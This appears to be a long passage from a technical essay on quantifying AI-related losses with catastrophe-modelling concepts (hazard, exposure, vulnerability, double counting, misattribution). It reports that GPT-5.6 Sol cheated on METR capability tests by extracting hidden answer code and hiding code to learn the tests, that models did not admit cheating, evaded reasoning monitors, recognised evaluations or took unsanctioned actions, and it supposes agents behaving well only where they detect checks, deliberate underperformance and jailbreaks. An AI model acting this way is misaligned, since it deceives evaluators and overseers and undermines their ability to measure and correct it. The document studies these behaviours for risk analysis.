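The running case shows how a rate per opportunity can belong to either intensity or frequency, depending on what the modeller counts as an event. After a faulty update, the agent sends 2% of the money to the wrong accounts. If all payments are the same size, this could mean that each payment has a 2% chance of going wrong. The event here is the faulty update, so the 2% belongs to intensity because it determines how much money is misdirected during the event. If the modeller counted each wrong payment as an event, the 2% would belong to frequency.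 Either choice works, but using the 2% in both places would make the estimate 50 times too small.

The choice also affects the worst years. Suppose the events in the running case came from a disposition and new training made them half as frequent. The average annual loss would fall from $1.4 million to $0.7 million, but each event would still cost $7 million. If the training instead halved the share of money misdirected in each event, the average would fall by the same amount and each event would cost $3.5 million. An insurer with $5 million in reserve could pay for a single event in the second case but not in the first.

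In a catastrophe model, vulnerability describes the harmed party, so it shouldn't change when a vendor replaces one AI model with another. That is a reason not to count an AI model's dispositions as vulnerability. The argument for counting them is that developers train models to behave well, so a harmful action looks like a safeguard failing, and FAIR would call the chance of that failure vulnerability.

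### Trained refusal

Refusal is the hardest case for this rule because it closely resembles a protective barrier. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and strengthening this refusal has the same effect on victims as improving a filter.

Suppose criminals ask a model for a forged invoice 1,000 times a year. The model refuses 95% of the requests, and an external filter blocks 80% of the forgeries it does produce, which leaves ten. Each forged invoice extracts $20,000 from a firm that fails to recover 75% of it. The yearly loss is

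$$1{,}000 \times 5\% \times 20\% \times \$20{,}000 \times 75\% = \$150{,}000$$

If a modeller treats refusal as reducing the hazard, the model has ten forged invoices a year and a vulnerability of 75%, while treating refusal and the filter as protection gives 1,000 attempts a year and a vulnerability of 0.75%. Both methods give an annual loss of $150,000. But if the criminals switched to an AI model that never refused and had no filter, a modeller using the second method would have to raise the victims' vulnerability from 0.75% to 75%, even though the victims had done nothing differently. It is therefore better to treat refusal as lowering the hazard's event frequency.

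An analyst should also keep refusal separate from the filter. A tester of the finished product will find that 1% of requests succeed, but that rate already includes the filter's effect. An analyst who mistakes it for the model's own rate will count the filter twice, and the estimate will fall to two forged invoices and $30,000. The distinction also matters if a thief copies the model, because the filter is a separate program and would stay behind. The copy would still refuse requests, at least until the thief retrained it, because refusal is part of the model.

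Refusal looks most like a safeguard when someone is trying to defeat it. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and its success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model. A model can therefore refuse nearly all plain requests and still be jailbroken by a skilled attacker. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, according to the documentation that thezvi quotes. The modeller needs separate refusal rates for plain requests and jailbreak attempts, weighted by how common each is.

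The definition of a disposition also has to specify what counts as one opportunity, because people can try repeatedly. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, a criminal who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An analyst who multiplied the number of such criminals by 5% would badly underestimate how many get help.

Refusal rates don't measure how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. OpenAI lists malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as two separate pathways to severe cyber harm. An opportunity for the first is a harmful request, but any ordinary task in which overstepping would help might be an opportunity for the second.

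### Cheating on capability tests

Separating capability from disposition is harder when a model cheats on the test of its capability. METR (2026) ran into this problem that June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would mark its work with.

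The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, which METR can't know from a run in which Sol cheated. Counting it as success credits Sol with solving a problem that it avoided. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

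The best way to treat cheating may depend on the loss being modelled. A firm that pays for working software gains nothing from a program that merely passes the tests, so for that firm cheating is a failure. For someone worried about break-ins, a model that finds an unguarded way around an obstacle has shown a relevant ability. In either case, an analyst who uses a time horizon that already penalises cheating shouldn't subtract another allowance for the same tendency.

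Like Sol, other models try to cheat. AISI reports that every model it tested for this behaviour attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The cheating rate therefore also depends on the test conditions, and a different set of tasks could change both that rate and the capability score.

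The measured rate of misbehaviour can also fall because monitors catch less of it. If a model misbehaves in 4% of runs and monitors catch 90% of those, the measured rate is 3.6%. If a later model misbehaves just as often but monitors catch only 30%, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

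There are early signs of that problem. OpenAI found that Astra models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly when testers had instructed them to. According to documentation that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated. The two models' similar alignment scores are therefore weaker evidence that they behave similarly in ordinary use.

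### When weak targets attract attacks

So far, frequency has depended on the model and its opportunities. It can also depend on the victims' vulnerability if an attacker looks for easy targets. Terrorism analysts have long faced this problem, and often write expected loss as threat times vulnerability times consequence:

$$\text{Expected loss} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{loss if successful}$$

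Vulnerability here is the chance that an attack succeeds, as in FAIR. The formula is correct for a given target, but the first factor may change when the second does.

Imagine two stations and a group that attacks one of them each year. An attack has an 80% chance of success and a successful one costs $10 million, so the expected loss is $8 million. The first station then improves its security and cuts the chance of success there to 20%. The saving depends on how the attackers respond. If $v_k$ is the chance of success at station $k$, one simple way to model their choice is

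$$P(\text{attack on station } k) = \frac{v_k^{\theta}}{\sum_j v_j^{\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly they prefer easy targets. At zero they choose at random, and when $\theta$ is very large they always choose the weaker station.

| How the attackers choose | Chance they attack the secured station | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random ($\theta = 0$) | 50% | $5.0m |
| In proportion to the chance of success ($\theta = 1$) | 20% | $6.8m |
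| Always the weaker station (very large $\theta$) | 0% | $8.0m |

A storm model would give the first answer and predict a saving of $3 million. In the last row there is no saving, because the whole threat moves to the other station. The fire-resistant roof had the opposite effect, because it also protected the neighbour. If both stations improved their security and the group still attacked one of them, the expected loss would fall to $2 million under any of the three rules.

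Terrorism modellers can use game theory to predict how attackers will respond to defences, or ask experts what the attackers want. Both approaches make the threat depend on the target's weakness, so the modeller has to recalculate the threat whenever the defences change. Large attacks are too rare for modellers to estimate a number like $\theta$ precisely, so the results depend heavily on judgement.

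The same calculation applies to criminals who use AI. Suppose they try to steal $20,000 from each of 60 firms a year. If they choose at random from the 600 firms in the running case, they hit 40 without a human check and 20 with one, and the firms lose $700,000 in total. If they choose only firms without a check, the total is $900,000. Touzet and colleagues list attackers' behaviour and choice of targets among the things that analyses of capability often miss.

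But AI may also make the choice of target matter less. The group in the example can attack only one station, so protecting one diverts the attack to the other. An attacker who can afford to attack both doesn't have to choose. Two attacks a year at 80% would cause $16 million in losses, and securing one station would save $6 million without raising the risk at the other. Automated attacks may become cheap enough for this. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's test of a simulated network, a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. That network had no security staff responding to the attack, so attacks on real targets would probably cost more.

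An AI agent acting without a criminal's instructions may choose its targets for different reasons than a criminal would. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in AISI's July incident while looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. It chose its targets at least partly because they could help with the task. A modeller who assumed that agents always target the weakest organisation might look for exposure in the wrong place.

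Agents might also respond to the checks. Suppose the invoice agent misdirected money only at the 400 firms without a human check. Each event would cost $6 million, and a model with a fixed intensity would predict that adding a check at those firms would reduce the loss to $2 million. If the agent behaved well wherever it detected a check, the loss would instead fall to zero. It would stay there only as long as the agent could not tell a careful approver from one who clicks "approve" on everything.

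## Double counting

Double counting means entering the same effect of a cause into a loss estimate more than once. For example, an analyst might count the extra firms that a widely used AI agent reaches as exposure, then raise the fault's intensity because reaching more firms makes it "bigger". If one cause has several separate effects, it belongs in several places in the calculation.

A method that Verisk has developed for modelling very large lawsuits, such as those over addictive opioids, shows the difference. The method assumes that plaintiffs are more likely to sue large companies than small ones, and that courts make large companies pay a greater share of the damages. A company's size therefore affects both the chance of a lawsuit and the cost of one. (Verisk sells the method, and describes both assumptions as widely accepted in the insurance industry.)

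Suppose a small company has a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit that would cost it $1 million, while a large company has a 20% chance of facing one that would cost it $3 million. Their expected losses are $100,000 and $600,000. The large company's size is correctly counted twice in its estimate, because size raises both the chance of a lawsuit and the cost of one.

An analyst might instead look up the average payout across all large companies, including those that nobody sued. That average is $600,000, and it already reflects the 20% chance of a lawsuit. If the analyst then multiplies it by 20%, they count that chance twice and get $120,000, a fifth of the correct figure.

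Double counting makes an estimate too low when the repeated factor is a probability and too high when it is a multiplier greater than one.

### Measuring strength by damage

Some double counting begins with the way people measure the hazard. The Modified Mercalli scale, for example, rates earthquake shaking by what people felt and which buildings fell, as does the scale that most European countries use. According to the British Geological Survey's summary of the European scale, many ordinary buildings have small cracks in their walls at degree 7, many partially collapse at degree 9, and most collapse completely at degree 11.

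An ordinary building in one town may be much weaker than one in another. Suppose sturdy houses lose 5% of their value for every 0.1 g of ground acceleration (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object), while weak houses lose 15%. An earthquake of 0.2 g then destroys 30% of the value of a town of weak houses. A seismologist who estimates the shaking from this damage, but assumes the houses were sturdy, will conclude that the ground shook at 0.6 g. If a modeller then puts 0.6 g into the damage function for weak houses, the model will predict that a repeat of the earthquake would destroy 90% of the town's value.

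Sturdy houses would have lost 10% in this earthquake. These houses were weak, which tripled the actual loss to 30%, and the model then tripled it again, to 90%.

The European Seismological Commission's *European Macroseismic Scale* (1998) corrects for this by having surveyors classify the buildings as well as the damage. Its six vulnerability classes run from A for the weakest buildings to F for the strongest. World Housing Encyclopedia's *Seismic Vulnerability Rating* (2015), which largely follows these classes, puts adobe and rubble stone in A, typical brick masonry in B and some reinforced concrete frames in C. The European scale also defines its words for quantities. According to *European Macroseismic Scale 1998 (EMS-98)*, a guide from Catalonia's geological institute (ICGC), "few" means roughly 1–15% of buildings, "many" means 15–55% and "most" means anything higher.

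If many adobe houses in one town and many concrete buildings in another have the same damage, a surveyor will give the second town a higher intensity, because it takes stronger shaking to damage concrete. In the example above, a surveyor who knew the houses were weak would correctly infer shaking of 0.2 g from the 30% loss.

The correction depends on classifying each building by its materials and design. If a surveyor classes a house as weak because it collapsed, the error returns in the opposite direction, and strong shaking will look mild. The classes also can't help where there is nothing to damage, or at degree 12, the top of the scale, where practically every structure is in ruins and stronger shaking would look the same. Japan's meteorological agency avoids these problems by calculating intensity from the recorded acceleration of the ground and how long the shaking lasts.

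Few tornadoes pass close enough to a suitable radar for their winds to be measured, so surveyors in the United States infer wind speeds from damage, using the Enhanced Fujita scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. On 31 May 2013, a tornado 2.6 miles wide, the widest on record, crossed the countryside near El Reno, Oklahoma. A mobile radar estimated its winds at 313 mph. But it hit few structures, and the worst damage surveyors found was a house whose walls had all collapsed, so its official rating is EF3, with winds of more than 155 mph.

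Another tornado that passed near El Reno two years earlier had radar-measured winds of 295 mph, slightly below the 2013 figure, and received the top rating of EF5. Radar measures wind some way above the ground, so neither figure is exactly the wind speed at the height of a house. Even so, the ratings probably differ more because of what was in each tornado's path than because of the wind.

A modeller who used EF3 as the intensity of the 2013 El Reno tornado would badly underestimate the damage it could do to a city. The rating is low partly because the tornado crossed empty fields, so the modeller's estimate for the city would include the low exposure of those fields.

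Trends in damage ratings can mislead in the same way. The United States recorded no EF5 tornadoes for about twelve years after May 2013. People disputed several high EF4 ratings from that period, so the gap isn't good evidence that the winds had weakened.

### AI incidents and capability tests

A scale that rates AI incidents by the harm they cause has the same flaw as a damage rating. Suppose the faulty update in the running case reaches two firms that each route $1 million through the invoice agent. It misdirects 2% of the money at both. The firm without a human check loses $15,000 and the firm with one loses $5,000, so the scale rates the incident at the first firm as three times as severe.

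An analyst might then treat severity as intensity. If the analyst assumes that a 2% fault typically causes a $5,000 loss, the $15,000 loss will look like the result of a 6% fault. Multiplying 6% of $1 million by the 75% that this firm fails to recover gives $45,000, three times its actual loss. This estimate counts the missing human check twice, once in the severity rating and again as vulnerability.

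The European earthquake scale suggests a remedy when intensity can only be inferred from the loss. If the record also shows how much the firm routed and whether it had a human check, an analyst can divide the $15,000 loss by the $1 million routed and by the 75% vulnerability to recover the intensity of 2%.

A harm-based scale can also make a dangerous fault look trivial, as with the El Reno tornado. Suppose a different update misdirects half of all payments but reaches only one firm, which is testing the agent on $2,000 of invoices. The firm has no human check and loses $750. Few people would investigate an incident of that size. If the same fault appeared after the firm had moved $1 million of invoices to the agent, the firm would lose $375,000.

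Rating incidents by harm is still sensible for deciding which victims need help first or which incidents a company must report to a regulator. The rating causes double counting only when someone uses it as the hazard intensity in a loss model.

Capability tests can also lead to double counting when evaluators leave the safeguards on. As with the forged invoices in the section on dispositions, a finished product's success rate already includes the effect of its filter, so an analyst who then adjusts for the filter counts it twice. Similarly, if a score is low because the model refused to attempt the task, an analyst who later subtracts something for refusals counts them twice. AISI avoids double counting the filter by switching off the safeguards before a test, but the result is then a poor measure of the product's safety.

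### One indicator feeding several factors

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the most detailed attempts so far to turn AI test scores into expected losses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, which range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to government hackers who steal missile designs. Every scenario uses the same four factors:

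$$\text{Yearly loss} = \text{actors} \times \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{actor} \cdot \text{year}} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The estimates start from a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure that ability. Cybench uses hacking exercises of the kind found in competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies have paid rewards for. For example, an expert might be asked how likely a criminal group is to break into a company using an AI that can solve a particular task but nothing harder.

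SaferAI approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. (Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.) Even so, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and give a range and a reason for each. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts and one human expert review the results. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the humans expected AI to increase losses far more than the simulated experts did. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

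Two benchmarks therefore inform up to four factors. That looks like double counting, but it needn't be. A benchmark score is evidence about what the AI can do, and an AI that writes working attack code could plausibly attract new criminals, let each of them attack more often and help more of the attacks succeed. These are different effects, so a modeller should count them all. If each of the four factors rises 1.5 times, the expected loss rises by

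$$1.5^4 \approx 5.1 \text{ times}$$

The design double counts an effect if experts give it as the reason for two increases. The effect most likely to be counted twice is the time AI saves. When the nine experts discussed how many attacks a group could launch in a year, some argued that AI would drastically shorten the slowest parts of the work, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Speed came up again when they discussed whether an attacker already inside a network could gain wider access.

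Suppose an attack used to take a group 100 hours and now takes about 67. The group could use the 33 hours it saves on each attack to launch 1.5 times as many attacks. Or it could launch as many as before and put the hours into better preparation, which might make each attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed. It can't spend the same hours on both. If experts raise both factors because of this one saving, only three of the four increases are real, and the expected loss rises by

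$$1.5^3 \approx 3.4 \text{ times}$$

The estimate of 5.1 would then be half as large again as it should be.

But speed can also have a second effect that uses up no working hours. An attacker who moves quickly through a network gives the defenders less time to notice. Some of the experts made this argument about gaining wider access, while others replied that speed matters less against automated defences. If success rises because defenders have less time to notice, both increases are real and 5.1 is the right answer. Whether the same two numbers involve double counting therefore depends on the reasons behind them.

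In SaferAI's methodology paper, Murray and colleagues advise against adding a step to an attack if the ways it could fail repeat those of an earlier step. The cyber models multiply the chances of getting through each step to calculate the chance of success, so a repeated way of failing would be counted twice. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics.

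One of these tactics is evading the victim's defences. An attacker whose malicious program sets off the antivirus software has failed both at evasion and at running the program, which the catalogue lists as a separate tactic. In some scenarios, SaferAI avoids counting this failure twice by leaving evasion out or setting its chance of success to 100%.

Double counting could change the result a lot. In the ransomware scenario, six of the steps have chances of success of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30% without AI, which multiply to about 3.3%. If a modeller added an evasion step with a 60% chance, the product would fall to about 2.0%, although the attackers would be no more likely to fail.

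Leaving out a step also has a drawback. AI might make attackers better at evasion, but the probability of a step fixed at 100% can't rise to reflect that. The cyber report says that such gains should appear in the other steps, for example as a higher chance of running the malicious program. An expert who doesn't know this might leave the gain out. SaferAI treats an attacker's preparations similarly. Failed preparation reduces the number of attempts, because the attack is never launched, and the quality of the preparation affects the later steps.

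Historical data can also lead to double counting. In the final step of the ransomware scenario, the victim pays, which happens about 30% of the time. Murray and colleagues mention that LockBit, a criminal service, was behind about 1,700 attacks in the United States that brought in $91 million, or about $53,000 per attack. That average includes the victims who paid nothing. A modeller who used it as the size of a ransom and then multiplied it by the 30% chance of payment would count the refusals twice and get $16,000 per attack. If 30% of LockBit's victims paid, the average ransom among those who did was nearly $180,000.

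Updating the starting estimates can also cause double counting. Most of the statistics behind them describe a period before criminals widely adopted AI. Cyber crime changes quickly, so the models need regular updates, but recent attack figures already include attacks that used AI. Suppose a type of attack succeeded 100 times a year before AI and 200 times a year with it. If the starting figure is updated to 200 and the model still applies the twofold increase for AI, it will predict 400 successful attacks a year instead of 200.

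Safeguards can also be counted twice. SaferAI's models assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities, because criminals can often get around safeguards or use models without any. The cyber report suggests that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gains this full access. That would be an improvement as long as the benchmark scores came from tests with the safeguards off, since scores from tests with them on would already reflect their effect.

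### Multiplying averages

A modeller who has removed every repeated effect can still go wrong by multiplying averages. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, which American officials were using to decide which sites to protect from terrorists. One of his objections was that the formula makes no allowance for correlation between the three. He also argued that the numbers were subjective and ambiguous, and that scores of this kind were a poor guide to dividing up a budget. (Attackers who choose their targets in response to defences, as described under dispositions, are a further difficulty.)

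Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability understates risk when the two are positively correlated. Suppose half of all targets score 0.2 on both factors and the other half score 0.8 on both. Both factors average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the product is 0.04 for targets in the first half and 0.64 for those in the second, so the true average is 0.34, and multiplying the averages misses about a quarter of the risk.

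| How the two scores are related | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|
| High threat goes with high vulnerability | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| No relation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High threat goes with low vulnerability | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The difference is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\mathbb{E}[T V] = \mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[V] + \mathrm{Cov}(T, V)$$

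The covariance is 0.09 in the first row and −0.09 in the last. The error grows with the number of factors. If consequence followed the same pattern as the other two scores in the first row, the product of the three averages would be 0.125 and the average of the products would be 0.26, so multiplying the averages would miss more than half of the risk.

The formula is still correct for a single target. The mistake is averaging across targets before multiplying. Catastrophe models avoid this by multiplying each building's value by that building's damage ratio and then adding up the results.

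In the running case, the average firm routes $1 million and fails to recover about 58% of what the agent misdirects. For the 600 firms, multiplying these averages gives the correct loss of $7 million, but only because firms with and without a human check route the same amount. Suppose instead that the 400 firms without a check route $1.25 million each, and the 200 with one route $500,000 each. The averages are unchanged, but the loss is $8 million. If the firms with a check instead routed $1.5 million each and the others $750,000, the loss would be $6 million.

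Either pattern could occur. Large firms can usually afford better controls, which would make the shortcut's estimate too high. But firms that trust an agent tend to give it more money and check it less, which would make the estimate too low. An analyst with only the averages can't tell whether $7 million is too high or too low.

Experts' opinions can be correlated in the same way as targets. Suppose half of a group of experts think that AI will multiply each of SaferAI's four factors by 1.2, and the other half say 1.8. Averaging the answers for each factor gives 1.5, which multiplies losses by 5.1. But the first half expect losses to be multiplied by 2.1 and the second half by 10.5, which average 6.3. The cyber models avoid this error by using one expert's estimates for all the factors in each simulated run, and then combining the runs.

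SaferAI's method leaves out some other links, as the methodology paper acknowledges. For example, the method doesn't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although crime that pays better should attract more criminals. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds from 5% to 10%, so the number of attackers grows from 100 to 150. If each attacker makes ten attempts a year, successful attacks rise from 50 to 150 a year. A modeller who kept the number of attackers at 100 would predict only 100 successful attacks.

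Adding the missing link could itself cause double counting. Murray and colleagues ask the experts to consider whether AI would tempt less skilled criminals to join in, so an expert who estimates 150 attackers may already have allowed for their better chances of success. A modeller who then raised that figure by another half would predict 225 successful attacks instead of 150. Touzet and colleagues rightly complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies between events, but adding them requires some knowledge of what the estimates already include.

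Errors can be correlated too. The methodology paper warns that testers may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately underperforms. Every factor estimated from the test scores would then be too low. If AI really multiplies each of the four factors by 1.5 but the estimate based on the tests is 1.2, each factor is a fifth too low, and the total increase is estimated at 2.1 times instead of 5.1. An analyst who treated the four errors as independent would expect overestimates to partly offset underestimates, and would be far too confident in the result.

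### How to find the fault

The simplest test is to change one component and hold the others fixed. Adding a human check at a firm should change its vulnerability but leave the intensity of a faulty update at 2%. If the recorded intensity also falls, someone has measured it from the damage. Florida's regulators use the same idea when they give every modelling firm identical winds and buildings. For the cyber models, an analyst could ask experts how likely each attack would be to succeed if a group launched as many attacks as before, and then if it launched 1.5 times as many. If the second estimate is lower because each attack gets less preparation, the number of attacks and their chance of success both depend on the same saved time.

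Writing out the units catches a different set of mistakes. In SaferAI's equation, the units of the four factors cancel to leave dollars per year. The 30% chance of payment is in paying victims per victim attacked, so the next factor has to be in dollars per paying victim. LockBit's $53,000 is in dollars per attack, so it doesn't fit. The same check would stop an analyst from multiplying the average payout across all large companies by their chance of facing a lawsuit. But it can't find errors in numbers without units, such as a "reach factor" of two or the two 1.5-fold increases that may come from one time saving.

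Extreme values often expose faults that give reasonable results in the middle of the range. The model of the town with weak houses predicted damage of 90%, which is possible, but if the real shaking had been 0.25 g instead of 0.2 g, the same method would have predicted a loss of 112.5% of the town's value. The analyst who confused severity with intensity estimated a loss of $45,000 at a firm where the agent had misdirected only $20,000. At the maximum vulnerability of 100%, a firm should lose exactly the amount misdirected.

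It is also useful to test the model with an AI that gives attackers no help, since it should then return the starting estimate. In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss was lower with current AI than with none. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges in the starting estimates with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the averages. Asking the simulated experts about an AI that gives no help would separate the two explanations, because any remaining drop would have to come from the ranges.

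These checks won't settle a case like the time saving unless the analyst also knows what the experts had in mind. Having another expert review the numbers is probably not enough. SaferAI tested one of its reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can find wrong numbers. But when two estimates count the same effect, each can be reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would have no reason to object to either.

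Dividing an attack into more steps makes double counting harder to avoid, because the same effect can be entered in more places. The methodology paper points out that narrow questions are easier to answer, but that experts may each imagine a different way for the attack to unfold. Their combined answers can then produce a total that doesn't describe any real attack.

Analysts therefore have to ask experts what they held constant, since experts may not follow even clear instructions. One of SaferAI's nine experts apparently ignored the starting value for a factor and gave an estimate with AI that was three times lower. The group discussions between the two rounds of estimates would be a good time to ask, since the experts are already explaining their reasons. For the time AI saves, the analyst could ask how many attacks a year the expert assumed when estimating the attackers' chance of success.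 If the number is the same as before AI, the expert may have assumed that the attackers spend the saved hours on preparation, and the analyst should find out before also raising the number of attempts.

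## Misattribution

Misattribution means assigning a loss, or a change in loss, to the wrong component. Unlike double counting, it can leave the total loss correct.

Suppose the faulty update in the running case costs the firms $7 million, and the vendor ships another faulty update the next year. The second one misdirects 3% of the money instead of 2%, and reaches 1,200 firms instead of 600, in the same mix. By then every firm with a human check has dropped it, so every firm permanently loses 75% of its misdirected money. The loss is $1,200 million × 3% × 75%, or $27 million.

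An analyst who didn't know about the checks would assume that the firms still fail to recover about 58% on average, as they did the year before. To account for the $27 million, the analyst would then have to conclude that the agent misdirected about 3.9% of the money. This estimate matches the firms' total losses exactly, but it wrongly attributes to the agent something the firms did.

Misattribution matters because different parties control the components. The developer has most control over the error rate. The deployer decides how much money to route through the agent and whether anyone checks it, and the harmed party can sometimes limit its own loss. In the running case, the firms are both deployer and harmed party. Relying on the analyst's figures, the vendor would look for a fault that had nearly doubled the error rate, and nobody would think to restore the checks. An insurer would charge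 the vendor too much for liability cover and the firms too little for their own. If the firms sued, the vendor might have to compensate them for money that a human check would have recovered.

### Dividing the $20 million

Even an analyst with the right figures has to decide how to divide the $20 million increase. Intensity rose by a factor of 1.5, exposure by a factor of 2, and the average unrecovered share by a factor of about 1.29, from 58% to 75%.

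If only the intensity had changed, the loss would have risen from $7 million to $10.5 million, so the hazard seems to explain $3.5 million. But the analyst could also change the intensity last. The other two changes alone bring the loss to $18 million, and the higher intensity then adds $9 million. There are six possible orders:

| Order of changes | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
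| Hazard, exposure, vulnerability | $3.5m | $10.5m | $6m |
| Hazard, vulnerability, exposure | $3.5m | $13.5m | $3m |
| Exposure, hazard, vulnerability | $7m | $7m | $6m |
| Exposure, vulnerability, hazard | $9m | $7m | $4m |
| Vulnerability, hazard, exposure | $4.5m | $13.5m | $2m |
| Vulnerability, exposure, hazard | $9m | $9m | $2m |

Every row adds up to $20 million. The amounts differ because a higher error rate costs more when more money passes through the agent and nobody checks it.

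Counting the changes in the order they happened doesn't solve the problem. If the agent got worse in January and the firms made their changes later, the hazard would account for $3.5 million. If the agent got worse in December, after the firms' changes, the hazard would account for $9 million, even though the agent would be just as bad and the loss just as large.

The analyst also cannot test each component separately and treat the results as shares of the increase. Changing each one first gives $3.5 million, $7 million and $2 million, which leaves $7.5 million of the increase unexplained. Changing each one last gives $9 million, $13.5 million and $6 million, which together exceed the increase by $8.5 million.

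The changed-last amounts are still the right ones for choosing a single remedy, because they measure what reversing one change would save now. Bringing the error rate back to 2% would save $9 million, and restoring the old checks would save $6 million. Doing both would save $13 million rather than $15 million, because the checks recover less when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

### The Shapley and logarithmic methods

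The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members, which also works for the components of a loss. It averages each component's contribution over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ L(\text{components before } i, \text{ and } i) - L(\text{components before } i) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, and $L$ is the loss when the components in brackets have changed and the others have not. For the hazard, the average of the six amounts in the table is

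$$\frac{3.5 + 3.5 + 7 + 9 + 4.5 + 9}{6} \approx \$6.1 \text{ million}$$

The same calculation gives about $10.1 million for exposure and $3.8 million for vulnerability. The three amounts add up to $20 million, and nobody has to choose an order for the factors.

The Shapley method splits joint effects equally. If intensity and exposure had both risen but the checks had stayed in place, the loss would have been $21 million, an increase of $14 million. Separately, the two changes add $3.5 million and $7 million. The other $3.5 million arises only when both changes happen together, and the method attributes half of it to each. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the agent or the firms makes it the correct one.

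An alternative uses the fact that the loss is a product. The three factors multiply to 27/7, or about 3.86, and the logarithms of factors add up when the factors multiply. Each component can therefore receive a share in proportion to its logarithm:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln r_i}{\ln (27/7)} \times \$20 \text{ million}$$

where $r_i$ is the factor by which component $i$ rose.

| Component | Factor | Changed first | Changed last | Shapley | Logarithmic |
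|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 1.5 | $3.5m | $9m | $6.1m | $6.0m |
| Exposure | 2 | $7m | $13.5m | $10.1m | $10.3m |
| Vulnerability | 1.29 | $2m | $6m | $3.8m | $3.7m |
| Total | 3.86 | $12.5m | $28.5m | $20m | $20m |

The two methods nearly agree here, but they have different weaknesses. The Shapley result depends on how finely the analyst divides the components. The number of firms reached might have doubled because the vendor's customers rose from 1,000 to 1,500 and the share that one update reaches rose from 60% to 80%. If the analyst enters these as two separate components, the hazard's Shapley amount falls from $6.08 million to $5.97 million, though nothing about the agent has changed. The hazard's amount under the logarithmic method stays the same.

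The logarithmic method fails if a factor starts or ends at zero, because zero has no logarithm. It also needs the loss to be a single product. The Shapley method works for any model that gives a loss for each combination of changes, but the number of combinations doubles with every added component. There are eight for three components and 1,024 for ten.

Neither method shows why a component changed. The vendor might have advertised the new agent as accurate enough to run without human checks, and the firms might have believed it. Both methods would still attribute the $3.8 million or so to vulnerability, which looks like the firms' responsibility. If the vendor had neither made the agent worse nor made the claim, the loss would have been $14 million, so the vendor's conduct would account for $13 million of the increase by the changed-last measure. Conversely, if the error rate rose because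 the firms gave the agent harder invoices, the firms would have caused some of the hazard's share. A court deciding who should pay would need to know why each component changed, as well as the arithmetic.

### Flood losses and economic growth

Researchers who study disasters face the same problem when they ask whether a changing climate has made floods and storms more expensive. Jongman (2018), in *Effective adaptation to rising flood risk*, reports that weather-related disasters cost more than $300 billion worldwide in 2017, a record. But Jongman also cites an estimate that the urban area exposed to floods in Europe has grown by 1,000% in 150 years, so losses could have risen a great deal even if the floods had stayed the same.

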